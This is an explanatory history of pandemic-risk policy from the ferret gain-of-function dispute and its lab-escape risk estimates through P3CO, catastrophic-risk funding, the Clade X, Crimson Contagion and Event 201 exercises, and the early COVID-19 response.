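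Anthony Fauci, whose institute was a key funder of influenza research, said in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks but that scientists had not done enough to involve the public, according to Medical News Today. Soon afterwards, 22 virologists announced plans for similar work on another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, objected that no international rules existed for deciding whether such projects should go ahead.

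### Two estimates of the risk

The publication dispute had been mainly about misuse, but Tom Inglesby, who had helped to design Dark Winter, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch concentrated on accidents. In their 2014 paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, they multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads widely and by the number of people who would then die.

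They estimated the chance of infection from two sources. American laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous agents had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. The laboratories of Fauci's institute had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent a year for each full-time worker.

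They estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance of wide spread. One of their sources was a computer simulation, Merler and colleagues' *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). Multiplying the two chances gave a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, or 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year.

Past influenza pandemics have infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain would kill between 1 percent of those infected, if it were greatly weakened, and 60 percent, if it were as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be. In a world of 7 billion people, these figures imply between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The article as first printed gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its inputs.) They estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Almost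 every year would pass without any deaths, but the average includes a very small chance of a pandemic that kills millions.

That range is wide mostly because the fatality rate varies 60-fold. Lipsitch and Inglesby presented the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. For example, the laboratories doing this work were often safer than those in the data, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, so the true risk could be lower. It could also be higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which made the infection rate look lower than it was, and because countries with weaker standards might take up the work.

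In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier used their method with different inputs. His laboratory, which ten people could enter, used airtight cabinets, experienced staff working in pairs, vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine, and he lowered his estimate of the risk for each of these. He concluded that an infection at his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years, which he compared with the earth's age of about 5 billion years.

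The two estimates are easiest to compare for one worker over one year:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Fouchier's is lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | 1 in 100 | under 1 in 70,000 | about 700 |
| Better containment and training | no adjustment | cut to 10% | 10 |
| Vaccination | no adjustment | cut to 35% | about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs | no adjustment | cut to 20% | 5 |
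| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60% | same starting range | 1 |
| Treated worker gives off less virus | no adjustment | cut to 1% | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | cut to 1% | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | no adjustment | halved | 2 |
| **Infection that spreads** | **1 in 2,000 to 1 in 170** | **1 in 4 trillion to 1 in 330 billion** | **about 2 billion** |

The starting rate, the reduction in virus given off and quarantine account for most of the gap. Fouchier got his low starting rate by excluding bacterial infections, which left no infections to count, and by dividing by everyone authorized to enter the registered laboratories. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that some of these people may have spent little time there, so they preferred to use hours actually worked. They also pointed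 out that seeing no viral infections does not make the risk zero. By a standard statistical rule, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, close to their own figure.

They called Fouchier's reductions for containment and quarantine arbitrary because he had no data for either. Based on clinical studies, they thought drugs and vaccination might reduce the amount of virus a worker sheds by a factor of five to eight, not 100. Some workers in the accident statistics had also been vaccinated or treated, so a further reduction for those measures counted their benefits twice.

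Fouchier also multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if each worked independently of the others. But drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, a quarantine that stops 99 percent of spread from the other nine lowers the overall risk only about ninefold. In Beijing, nobody noticed either infection when it happened. A mix-up like the CDC's could also expose people in another building, who would have had neither the vaccine nor the training. When an estimate is as low as once in 33 billion years, an assumption behind it is far more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. Klotz (2015) doubted that Fouchier's conversion of probabilities into years was very informative.

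Fouchier had better arguments about the worst case. He said that mild H5N1 cases often go unrecorded, so the real fatality rate could be far below 60 percent, and that a virus adapted to ferrets might become less harmful to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many missed cases. None of the six ferrets infected through the air had died, but with so few animals the true death rate could still have been as high as 46 percent. The laboratory infections recorded in the United States from 2004 to 2010 had not spread to anyone else, but none of them involved a virus, let alone one selected for its ability to spread.

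A compromise calculation starts from the 0.2 percent infection rate and accepts Fouchier's tenfold cut in risk for better containment and his halving of it for ferret adaptation. It also assumes that drugs and vaccination made a worker eight times less infectious. The chance of a pandemic is then between 1 in 1.6 million and 1 in 130,000 for each laboratory-year. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's fatality rates, the average toll per laboratory-year is still between about 10 deaths and 12,000 deaths.

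### What the experiments were good for

Supporters said the ferret studies had proved that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals and had given surveillance teams specific changes to look for. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding some of these changes in viruses there. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody could tell whether this had improved the CDC's decisions, because no one had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain in advance. The strain behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, so a team relying on that sign might have overlooked the strain.

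They also noted a tension in Fouchier's defense, because if results in ferrets are a poor guide to what happens in people, the altered viruses are less dangerous but the list of warning signs is also less useful. For example, if the experiments produced a virus dangerous to people only one time in four, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered very high, and surveillance teams would be looking for the wrong virus three times out of four.

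Lipsitch and Inglesby compared the studies with other uses of the same money, such as safer influenza research or better vaccines. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) based a similar argument on the Nuremberg Code, which allows experiments that endanger people only if safer methods cannot provide the same benefit. This is a strong argument against justifying the studies by any unexpected discoveries they might produce, since safer research can produce those too. It is weaker against justifying them by the proof that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which, as supporters said, required making such a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted the proof but saw no sign that it had changed any government's preparations.

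### The funding pause and P3CO

In July 2014, while the CDC incidents were in the news, critics called the Cambridge Working Group warned that creating new, highly transmissible strains of dangerous viruses "poses substantially increased risks" (quoted in ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen*). That October, the US government stopped new funding for projects it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. About 18 NIH projects may have met this definition. Ordinary surveillance and vaccine development continued.

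The term "gain-of-function research" also caused problems because, taken literally, it includes altering a microbe so that it makes insulin. Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments*, noted that many scientists found the phrase inexact, and Gigi Gronvall later called it "a terrible, terrible term" in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024). Officials writing a rule needed a definition that covered the few experiments that might start a pandemic but excluded hundreds that could not.

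The NSABB recommended resuming funding once the government had a system for reviewing the riskiest projects. The Department of Health and Human Services introduced one in December 2017, and funding resumed. The framework, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), applied to pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. According to Resnik, a project needed this review if it involved such a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. Reviewers had to judge what was "likely", often before anyone had done the experiment.

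By then the government accepted that a small class of legitimate research could endanger the public and needed special review, but not that the research should end. Fouchier still thought the risk negligible, though he wanted any laboratory doing the work to match his own precautions. In *Scientific American*, Lipsitch had welcomed the pause as a chance to hold a debate that had stalled years earlier. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the promised benefits had not yet appeared.

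P3CO governed the department's own funding decisions, so it did not apply to work funded in other ways. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews before the work began, require approval from senior officials, and seek common rules with other countries. They published these proposals in January 2020, shortly before the origin of COVID-19 came to dominate the debate.

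## 2008 to 2019: catastrophic-risk researchers, funders and pandemic exercises

The dispute over the ferret studies concerned a few laboratories. During the same years, a small group of philosophers and scientists was asking more broadly what could destroy civilization or end the human species. Few of them had worked in public health or arms control. They came to study biological risks by comparing them with other dangers, which included AI from the beginning.

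The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that covered both biological weapons and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Its 26 contributors also wrote about nuclear war, asteroids and climate change. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he had founded in 2005. At an Oxford conference in 2008, participants estimated the chance that various disasters would wipe out humanity before 2100. Their median estimates were 0.05 percent for a natural pandemic, 2 percent for an engineered one and 5 percent for superintelligent AI.

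These numbers are weak evidence about the risk. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) pointed out that nobody had checked how well the participants estimated probabilities or corrected for who chose to answer. But the fortyfold gap between natural and engineered pandemics reflects a belief that shaped much of the later work. A germ that kills its hosts quickly often spreads less, so evolution tends to work against germs that are both extremely deadly and extremely contagious. A human designer might get around that limit. The case for doubt is that a disease could kill everyone only if it reached remote populations, overcame rare genetic resistance and defeated every countermeasure.

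In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started a similar institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Rees had already given civilization only even odds of surviving the century, partly because of biotechnology. Both institutes had researchers who studied AI and others who studied biology. Cambridge staff later helped write *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) with specialists in public health and invasive species.

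Research on biological risk and AI risk also came to share some vocabulary. In 2011 Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, and his examples included the genome of a lethal pathogen. Biologists already had the idea of dual-use research, but Bostrom's term applied equally well to computer code. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and cited biotechnology's long debate about responsible publication as a precedent.

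### Ebola and its effect on policy

Governments also learned from a real epidemic in 2014, when Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had poor disease surveillance. More than 27,000 people caught it and 11,000 died. *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (Morrison, 2018) called the response by the United States, WHO and others ad hoc and chaotic. President Obama's administration took months to see how badly WHO was failing, and WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. In September Obama announced that up to 3,000 troops would go to Liberia, the first American deployment of its kind against an infectious disease. A traveler then infected two nurses in Dallas, and fear spread across the country during an election season. Obama appointed Ron Klain as coordinator in the third week of October.

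Bill Gates, whose foundation was among the largest private funders of global health, drew a wider lesson in a TED talk in March 2015. He said that a highly infectious virus was more likely than a war to kill over 10 million people in the coming decades. Ebola had stopped partly through luck, because it does not spread through the air and had reached few large cities. Gates wanted stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve of medical workers, faster vaccine research and regular "germ games". The last such game in the United States, he said, had been in 2001, apparently meaning Dark Winter, and the germs had won. (He overlooked Atlantic Storm in 2005.)

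The Obama administration had launched the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to improve countries' laboratories and disease surveillance, shortly before the West African Ebola outbreak was identified. The United States gave the effort $1 billion in emergency funding because of Ebola, and more than 60 countries eventually joined. In 2016 the White House also created a directorate for global health security and biodefense within the National Security Council staff. Its first head, Beth Cameron, described the job in *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (The Washington Post, 2020). Her team tracked outbreaks, whether natural or caused by people, including H7N9 influenza in China and a yellow fever epidemic in Angola that threatened to use up the world's vaccine. The team reported to a senior coordinator who could get several departments to act at once.

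### Open Philanthropy's grants

Private money for biosecurity research grew at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, was funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2016 it recommended $2.7 million for a fellowship program at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the successor to the center that had organized Dark Winter. The next grant, in January 2017, was for $16 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) justified that grant on the grounds that the field had little independent policy research and that almost nobody had recently worked on biological events large enough to threaten the world.

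Other organizations received smaller sums. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) announced $3.5 million for a university research center, and NTI, originally a nuclear security organization, got $6 million. In September 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $20.2 million for Johns Hopkins. These five grants total about $48 million, which was small compared with the nearly $13 billion that the US government expected to spend on health security programs in 2017, but large for the recipients. The 2017 grant to the Johns Hopkins center was worth about $5.3 million a year and would raise its annual budget to roughly $8 million, so one donor was providing about two thirds of the budget. Open Philanthropy thought the money would make the center more independent, because its staff had relied on government contracts and spent much of their time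 managing them.

Open Philanthropy put biosecurity and AI in the same program, under global catastrophic risks. It also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, and in March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. People also moved between these organizations. Piers Millett had worked on the Biological Weapons Convention for the United Nations before he joined the Oxford institute. His co-author there, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, later moved to Open Philanthropy and handled the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant. Jaime Yassif, who had handled the 2017 grant, was a vice president of NTI by the time *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) appeared. Cameron also went to NTI and helped design its biological program, according to CSIS's *Elizabeth "Beth" Cameron*. These ties explain how an argument about AI could quickly reach people who worked on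 pandemics, and the other way round, though they don't show that the members agreed on everything.

### A definition without a death toll

In July 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first working definition of global catastrophic biological risks. Its test was whether governments and the private sector could together control the event. The definition covered natural, deliberate and accidental disasters that would strike suddenly and, if unchecked, do lasting damage to economies, governments or international relations. The center's announcement, *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological* (2017), noted that others had already called nuclear war, climate change and AI global catastrophic risks.

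The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 100 million as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. It relies on a failure of control, which depends on the response as well as the pathogen. The same virus might be manageable with good surveillance and spare vaccine factories, but catastrophic without them. In a commentary published with the definition, four Stanford scholars warned that fragile health systems could turn manageable risks into catastrophic ones. Marc Lipsitch pointed out that even an event that went on to kill 100 million people might not look exceptional at first. Officials therefore cannot use the definition to decide in the first week which outbreaks to take seriously.

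### Pricing the prevention of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to work out whether it was worth spending any money to reduce the most extreme risks. They calculated the cost of saving one year of life as C/(N × L × R), where C is the amount spent, N is the expected number of events per century, L is the life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes.

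For C, the cost, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used $250 billion. The World Bank had estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. They assumed that a century of this protection would also prevent 20 percent of deaths from biological attacks, but would reduce the extinction risk by only 1 percent, because an attacker capable of ending humanity would probably have planned around medical countermeasures.

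L is very large for extinction because it includes the life-years of people not yet born. If 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any one time for the next 1.6 million years, extinction would mean the loss of 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, which was rounded down to 10^16.

They estimated the probability of extinction in three ways. The first was the 2008 conference survey. The second started from a consultancy's estimate that accidents in American research on enhanced pathogens had a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. They doubled this to include misuse, multiplied by four to include other countries, and guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. The third used a statistical pattern in past wars and terrorist attacks, which become rarer at a steady rate as the death toll rises. They extended the pattern to attacks that kill more than 5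 billion people and assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction.

| Event | Expected number per century | Loss per event | Risk removed | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 100 | 1 to 10 deaths | 20% | $25 million to $250 million |
| Larger attack | 10 | 100 to 1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5 million to $25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
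| Extinction (survey) | 0.0005 to 0.02 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $0.13 to $5 |
| Extinction (pathogen research) | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction (past attacks and wars) | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $18 to $50 |

For example, 10,000 deaths in a disaster mean 500,000 lost life-years, at 50 years per person. Spending $250 billion to prevent a fifth of that loss saves 100,000 life-years, at $2.5 million each. At the lowest estimate of extinction risk, the same spending saves 160 million life-years on average, at about $1,600 each. Even their highest cost per life-year for extinction was less than a hundredth of their lowest for a disaster.

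The result depends mostly on how much future generations count. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5 percent a year, the pathogen-research model gave a cost of $330,000 to $16 million per life-year. They accepted that ordinary health care would then be a better use of money, but still thought that biosecurity spending should go to the worst cases first. That priority is doubtful on this model, because the new range overlaps the $250,000 to $2.5 million range for disasters. The 1 percent reduction is also a guess, and if the true figure were a thousandth of that, every extinction cost in the table would be a thousand times higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and they recommended more research before anyone spent large sums.

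Some of their other proposals were cheap. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year to run, while the equivalent organization for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. That comparison is a good argument for a larger staff, regardless of how much weight one gives to people living a million years from now.

### The objection about ordinary outbreaks

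Milton Leitenberg had complained in 2005 that fear of bioterrorism drew attention away from diseases that kill people every year. The new network was even more vulnerable to this criticism, because the event it feared most had never happened. The network was also small. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019, via PreventionWeb) described concern about these risks as confined to "a discrete set of scientists and organizations", mainly in Europe and the United States. The Johns Hopkins center intended the report to widen that group by explaining how to issue "a call to action". Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the center gave global catastrophes a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, so the donor's priorities probably changed what some of the staff worked on.

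Open Philanthropy answered that the same systems stop both large and small outbreaks. Surveillance, emergency medical teams and drug distribution are useful against Ebola, and stopping an epidemic early is one of the best ways to prevent a global one. The center planned to devote only a third of its money and staff time to global catastrophes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation fits this answer better than its headline result suggests. Every row of their table describes the same $250 billion program of basic health improvements, so the same spending would reduce the risk of both extinction and smaller attacks. The table also leaves out the natural pandemics that the program would prevent.

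This reply is convincing for general health systems, but less so for contingency plans that only an extreme event would require, or for how senior officials spend their time, since they can rehearse only a few crises. The network influenced how officials spent that time mainly through its exercises.

### The end of the White House directorate

Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, the White House's senior director for global health security, left on May 9, 2018, the day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed a new Ebola outbreak. National Security Adviser John Bolton broke up Ziemer's directorate in a reorganization. The following month, J. Stephen Morrison, a health policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that nobody could tell who would be in charge during a dangerous outbreak.

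Tim Morrison, who ran the successor office for a year, disputed this account in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020). He said that Bolton had merged three overlapping directorates into one that covered weapons proliferation and biodefense, and that the combined staff was stronger. The National Security Council staff had quadrupled to nearly 400 since the Clinton years, and officials from both parties thought it was too large. His staff wrote a national biodefense strategy in 2018.

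Cameron and J. Stephen Morrison both said that biological experts had stayed at the White House. But it lost an office devoted solely to biological threats and a senior official who could take that office's warnings to the highest levels of government. Cameron thought this slowed the response to COVID-19 but said that nobody could measure the full effect. Anthony Fauci told Congress that it would be nice to still have the office, though he would not necessarily call closing it a mistake, as Riechmann reported in *Trump disbanded NSC pandemic unit that experts had praised*. Concern about the closure predated the pandemic. A CSIS study recommended restoring the directorate in November 2019, according to The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*.

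### Clade X

Six days after Ziemer left, the Johns Hopkins center held a day-long tabletop exercise at a Washington hotel, with money from Open Philanthropy. Ten people played American leaders in a series of National Security Council meetings. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* lists Tara O'Toole, who had helped to design Dark Winter, as secretary of homeland security. Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, played the CDC director, and Representative Susan Brooks of Indiana played a member of Congress. Nearly 150 guests attended, and others watched online.

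In the Clade X scenario, a new respiratory disease appeared in Germany and Venezuela. The players later learned that a group wanting to reduce the human population had engineered and released the virus. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed to prevent or reduce the* (2018) put the toll at 150 million deaths within a year, 15 million of them in the United States. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* gave the same total, but after 20 months without a vaccine.

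The designers called their virus only moderately contagious and moderately lethal. This answered one complaint about Dark Winter, whose outcome depended on an unusually high transmission rate. The discussion was more useful than the death toll, which still came from a fictional model and is not a forecast. The players wanted one person in charge who ranked above the departments and had access to the president. The White House had lost the official closest to that description a week earlier. Brooks complained that one advocacy group after another was coming to her about vaccines without understanding the situation.

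The center's six recommendations included making vaccines for new diseases within months, building a stronger public health system and planning how to use every American hospital in a catastrophe. Only one, on research that could increase the risk of a pandemic, was mainly about laboratory-made threats. The others would also have helped against a natural disease, which supports Open Philanthropy's defense of its grants. A member of the center's staff wrote in the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018) that the world could in theory catch and stop a pandemic early but probably would not.

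Within four months of the Clade X exercise, its organizers had briefed congressional staff, the CDC and a Biological Weapons Convention meeting. NTI brought a shorter version to Capitol Hill, and CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes another short version, run for a commission that included members of Congress.

### Crimson Contagion

The federal government ran its own, much larger test in 2019. In August, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a four-day functional exercise, in which staff use their real operations centers and procedures. Participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and 87 hospitals.

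The imagined disease was an H7N9 influenza that tourists carried home from China. It reached Chicago first, and stockpiled vaccines did not match it. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need a hospital and 586,000 to die. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, so it tested decisions and supplies but could not show whether anyone would have noticed the outbreak in time.

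According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), federal plans put the department in charge of a pandemic, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments. It probably could not have used the main disaster fund, held by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), because the fund's governing law does not mention pandemics in its definition of a major disaster. HHS would have needed more than $10 billion immediately, and any delay while Congress provided the money would have let other countries buy the available supplies first. American factories could not make enough of almost anything required, including vaccines, masks and needles, and imports would not have made up the shortage.

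HHS and FEMA also kept their information in different computer systems and sent the White House separate briefings, which left people unsure which was official. States did not know how to ask for supplies or why the federal government turned some requests down. They closed schools at different times, which caused more confusion. Some things went well, including the virtual meetings that officials held instead of gathering in person.

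These findings are better evidence than those of Clade X, because the people who got confused were often the ones who would do the work in a real emergency. HHS had little opportunity to act on them. Robert Kadlec, who directed the exercise, signed his summary on December 9, 2019, and the full report is dated January 2020. The department restricted the report to people who needed to know. The public learned of a draft in March 2020 from a New York Times story, which Pulse Uganda reprinted as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. HHS released the final version that September in response to a records request.

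### Event 201

On October 18, 2019, the Johns Hopkins center held another tabletop exercise, Event 201, in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Open Philanthropy again paid for it. The name came from an estimate that the world has about 200 epidemics a year, any of which might grow into a pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists 15 players, many from companies such as Lufthansa, Marriott, UPS and Johnson & Johnson. The others included George Gao, head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA.

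Participants in the exercise faced a fictional new coronavirus that had passed from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. The designers modeled the virus on SARS but let people with mild symptoms spread it, which made it much harder to contain. In the scenario, cases doubled every week at first, no vaccine was possible in the first year, and 65 million people had died after 18 months. A real coronavirus pandemic began within months, and some people took the exercise as proof of a plot. SARS was an obvious model because it had shown in 2003 that a coronavirus could spread around the world.

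The three hosts made seven recommendations. They said governments should agree in advance how to use companies' logistics and communications in a pandemic, build up international stockpiles, and pay for more vaccine and drug production. They also wanted countries to keep trade and travel going, protect essential parts of the economy, and work with media companies against false information. Businesses, they said, should lobby for better preparation.

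The players had spent three and a half hours on medical countermeasures, trade and travel, finance, and communications, and the recommendations unsurprisingly concentrated on those subjects. The agenda had no separate session on early detection or on how long people would tolerate restrictions on their daily lives.

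## 2020 to 2021: what COVID-19 showed about response systems

Two months after Event 201, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating patients for a pneumonia they could not identify. The disease, COVID-19, then tested all five links of the response system in nearly every country. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. That is about three times the official count of COVID-19 deaths. The difference includes people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis and people who died of other causes because they could not get care.

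The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths. All these figures are estimates, partly because WHO receives a cause of death for only about a third of the people who die each year. For 2020 and 2021 together, different methods give similar world totals. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gives a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million, and *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* estimates 15.9 million. Estimates for individual countries are less certain, which later made it harder for researchers to work out whether preparation had saved lives.

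In May 2020 WHO's member states asked for an independent review of the international response. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported a year later. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), covers the first 16 months, when the disease was still killing more than 10,000 people a day. In the summary, the panel says it found "weak links at every point in the chain of preparedness and response".

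### Detection and the cost of delay

Doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm fairly quickly. On December 24, 2019, they sent a private laboratory a sample from a patient who was not responding to treatment, and on December 30 the city's health commission warned hospitals. By the next day, WHO had heard of the outbreak from three sources. Taiwan's disease control agency had written to ask about news reports, an online alert service had posted a machine translation of one report, and WHO's office in China had seen a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission.

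Information then moved more slowly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by January 2, but scientists in other countries had no public sequence until January 11. Chinese experts confirmed only on January 20 that the disease was spreading between people, a week after Thailand had confirmed a case in a traveler from Wuhan. WHO had warned that such spread was possible, but the Independent Panel thought WHO could have told governments to assume it was happening until evidence showed otherwise. A rule like that would cause some false alarms, and governments that react to several of them may ignore the next warning. The panel proposed the rule for new respiratory diseases, for which a late warning is especially harmful.

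In the United States, the worst early failure was in testing. Scientists in Washington State, New York and California began checking their own tests in late January, but the FDA was not ready to authorize them, and CDC officials insisted that laboratories use the agency's test. The CDC began shipping kits on February 6. Three days later, public health laboratories reported that the kits did not work. The FDA did not let other laboratories use their own tests until February 29, according to Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (2020). During those 20 days, US officials could test few people, and officials in many countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan. Testing was therefore likely to miss people who had caught the virus in their own country.

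The harm from such a delay depends on how fast infections grow. If cases double every *d* days, waiting *t* days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of three days, a 14-day wait allows 4.7 doublings, so 100 cases become about 2,500. A health department that can trace the contacts of 100 patients will probably give up when there are 2,500. The panel found that contact tracing often failed for this reason in places that started it late.

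This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same throughout the delay, which means that nobody becomes more careful and the virus does not run short of people to infect. That is reasonable for the first weeks of a new disease, but less so once people start to stay home. The answer also depends heavily on the doubling time. A 14-day delay multiplies cases by seven if they double every five days, and by four if they double every week. Acting two weeks earlier would not necessarily have prevented 24 of every 25 deaths, because an epidemic can start growing again when restrictions end.

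### The decisions of February 2020

WHO's highest alert in 2020 was a public health emergency of international concern. Its expert committee was divided on whether to recommend declaring one on January 22 and 23, and WHO did so on January 30, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria a week earlier. But most governments did little even after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much. Many waited to act until March, around the time WHO began to use the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning under the International Health Regulations. By then 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases.

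The panel called February "a lost month". It thought governments had not understood the threat or known how to respond, and had preferred waiting to disrupting people's lives on uncertain evidence.

The panel compared 28 countries with low, middling and high death rates to see what worked. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam tried to stop transmission altogether. Most countries that tried this put one national body in charge. The successful countries found cases quickly, traced contacts, and gave people money and a place to isolate. No single measure, such as masks or closed schools, was enough. Countries with the worst results had uncoordinated plans and leaders who dismissed scientific evidence. These comparisons are useful, but the panel chose countries partly by their results and then looked for reasons, which makes it easy to see good leadership in any country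 with few deaths.

Geography also helped. Seven places had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021 combined: Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Iceland, Japan, Mongolia, New Zealand and Taiwan. All except Mongolia are islands, which can close their borders more easily. Geography cannot be the whole explanation, since Thailand and Vietnam did well despite long land borders, and Britain did badly despite being an island.

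Practice may have mattered too. More than 70 people in Taiwan died of SARS in 2003, and the government held outbreak exercises every year afterwards. By August 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths.

American leaders acted late and then disagreed with each other. In the third week of January, according to Scientific American, President Donald Trump posted one tweet about the virus, a reassuring one, and about 40 about his impeachment, his rallies and defeating the Democrats. In March the CDC stopped giving press briefings, while the administration told the public that the virus was less serious than health experts were saying. States then adopted different control measures.

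### Shortages and full hospitals

In early February 2020, WHO's director-general warned of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits. By March, the world's factories could make about 40 percent less protective equipment than health services needed. Many countries had used up the stockpiles they built after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and production depended on a few companies and countries. By April, 75 governments had restricted exports of medical goods. These restrictions may have helped hospitals in the countries that imposed them, but they reduced supplies elsewhere.

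Cooperation between buyers reduced the damage. African governments set up a joint purchasing platform to make it harder for richer countries to outbid them, and a United Nations supply system eventually delivered half of the essential supplies that reached low- and middle-income countries. Oxygen remained a problem because up to half of health facilities in poor settings had lacked a reliable supply for years, and no international agency was clearly responsible for providing it.

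The shortages soon affected care. At least 17,000 health workers died of COVID-19 in the pandemic's first year, and the Independent Panel thought missing equipment had contributed. In Spain, many intensive care units had two or three times as many patients as they were built for. In rich countries, many people died in nursing homes. The hospitals that coped best hired retired staff and trainees, moved other workers to where patients needed them, postponed surgery and saw more patients remotely.

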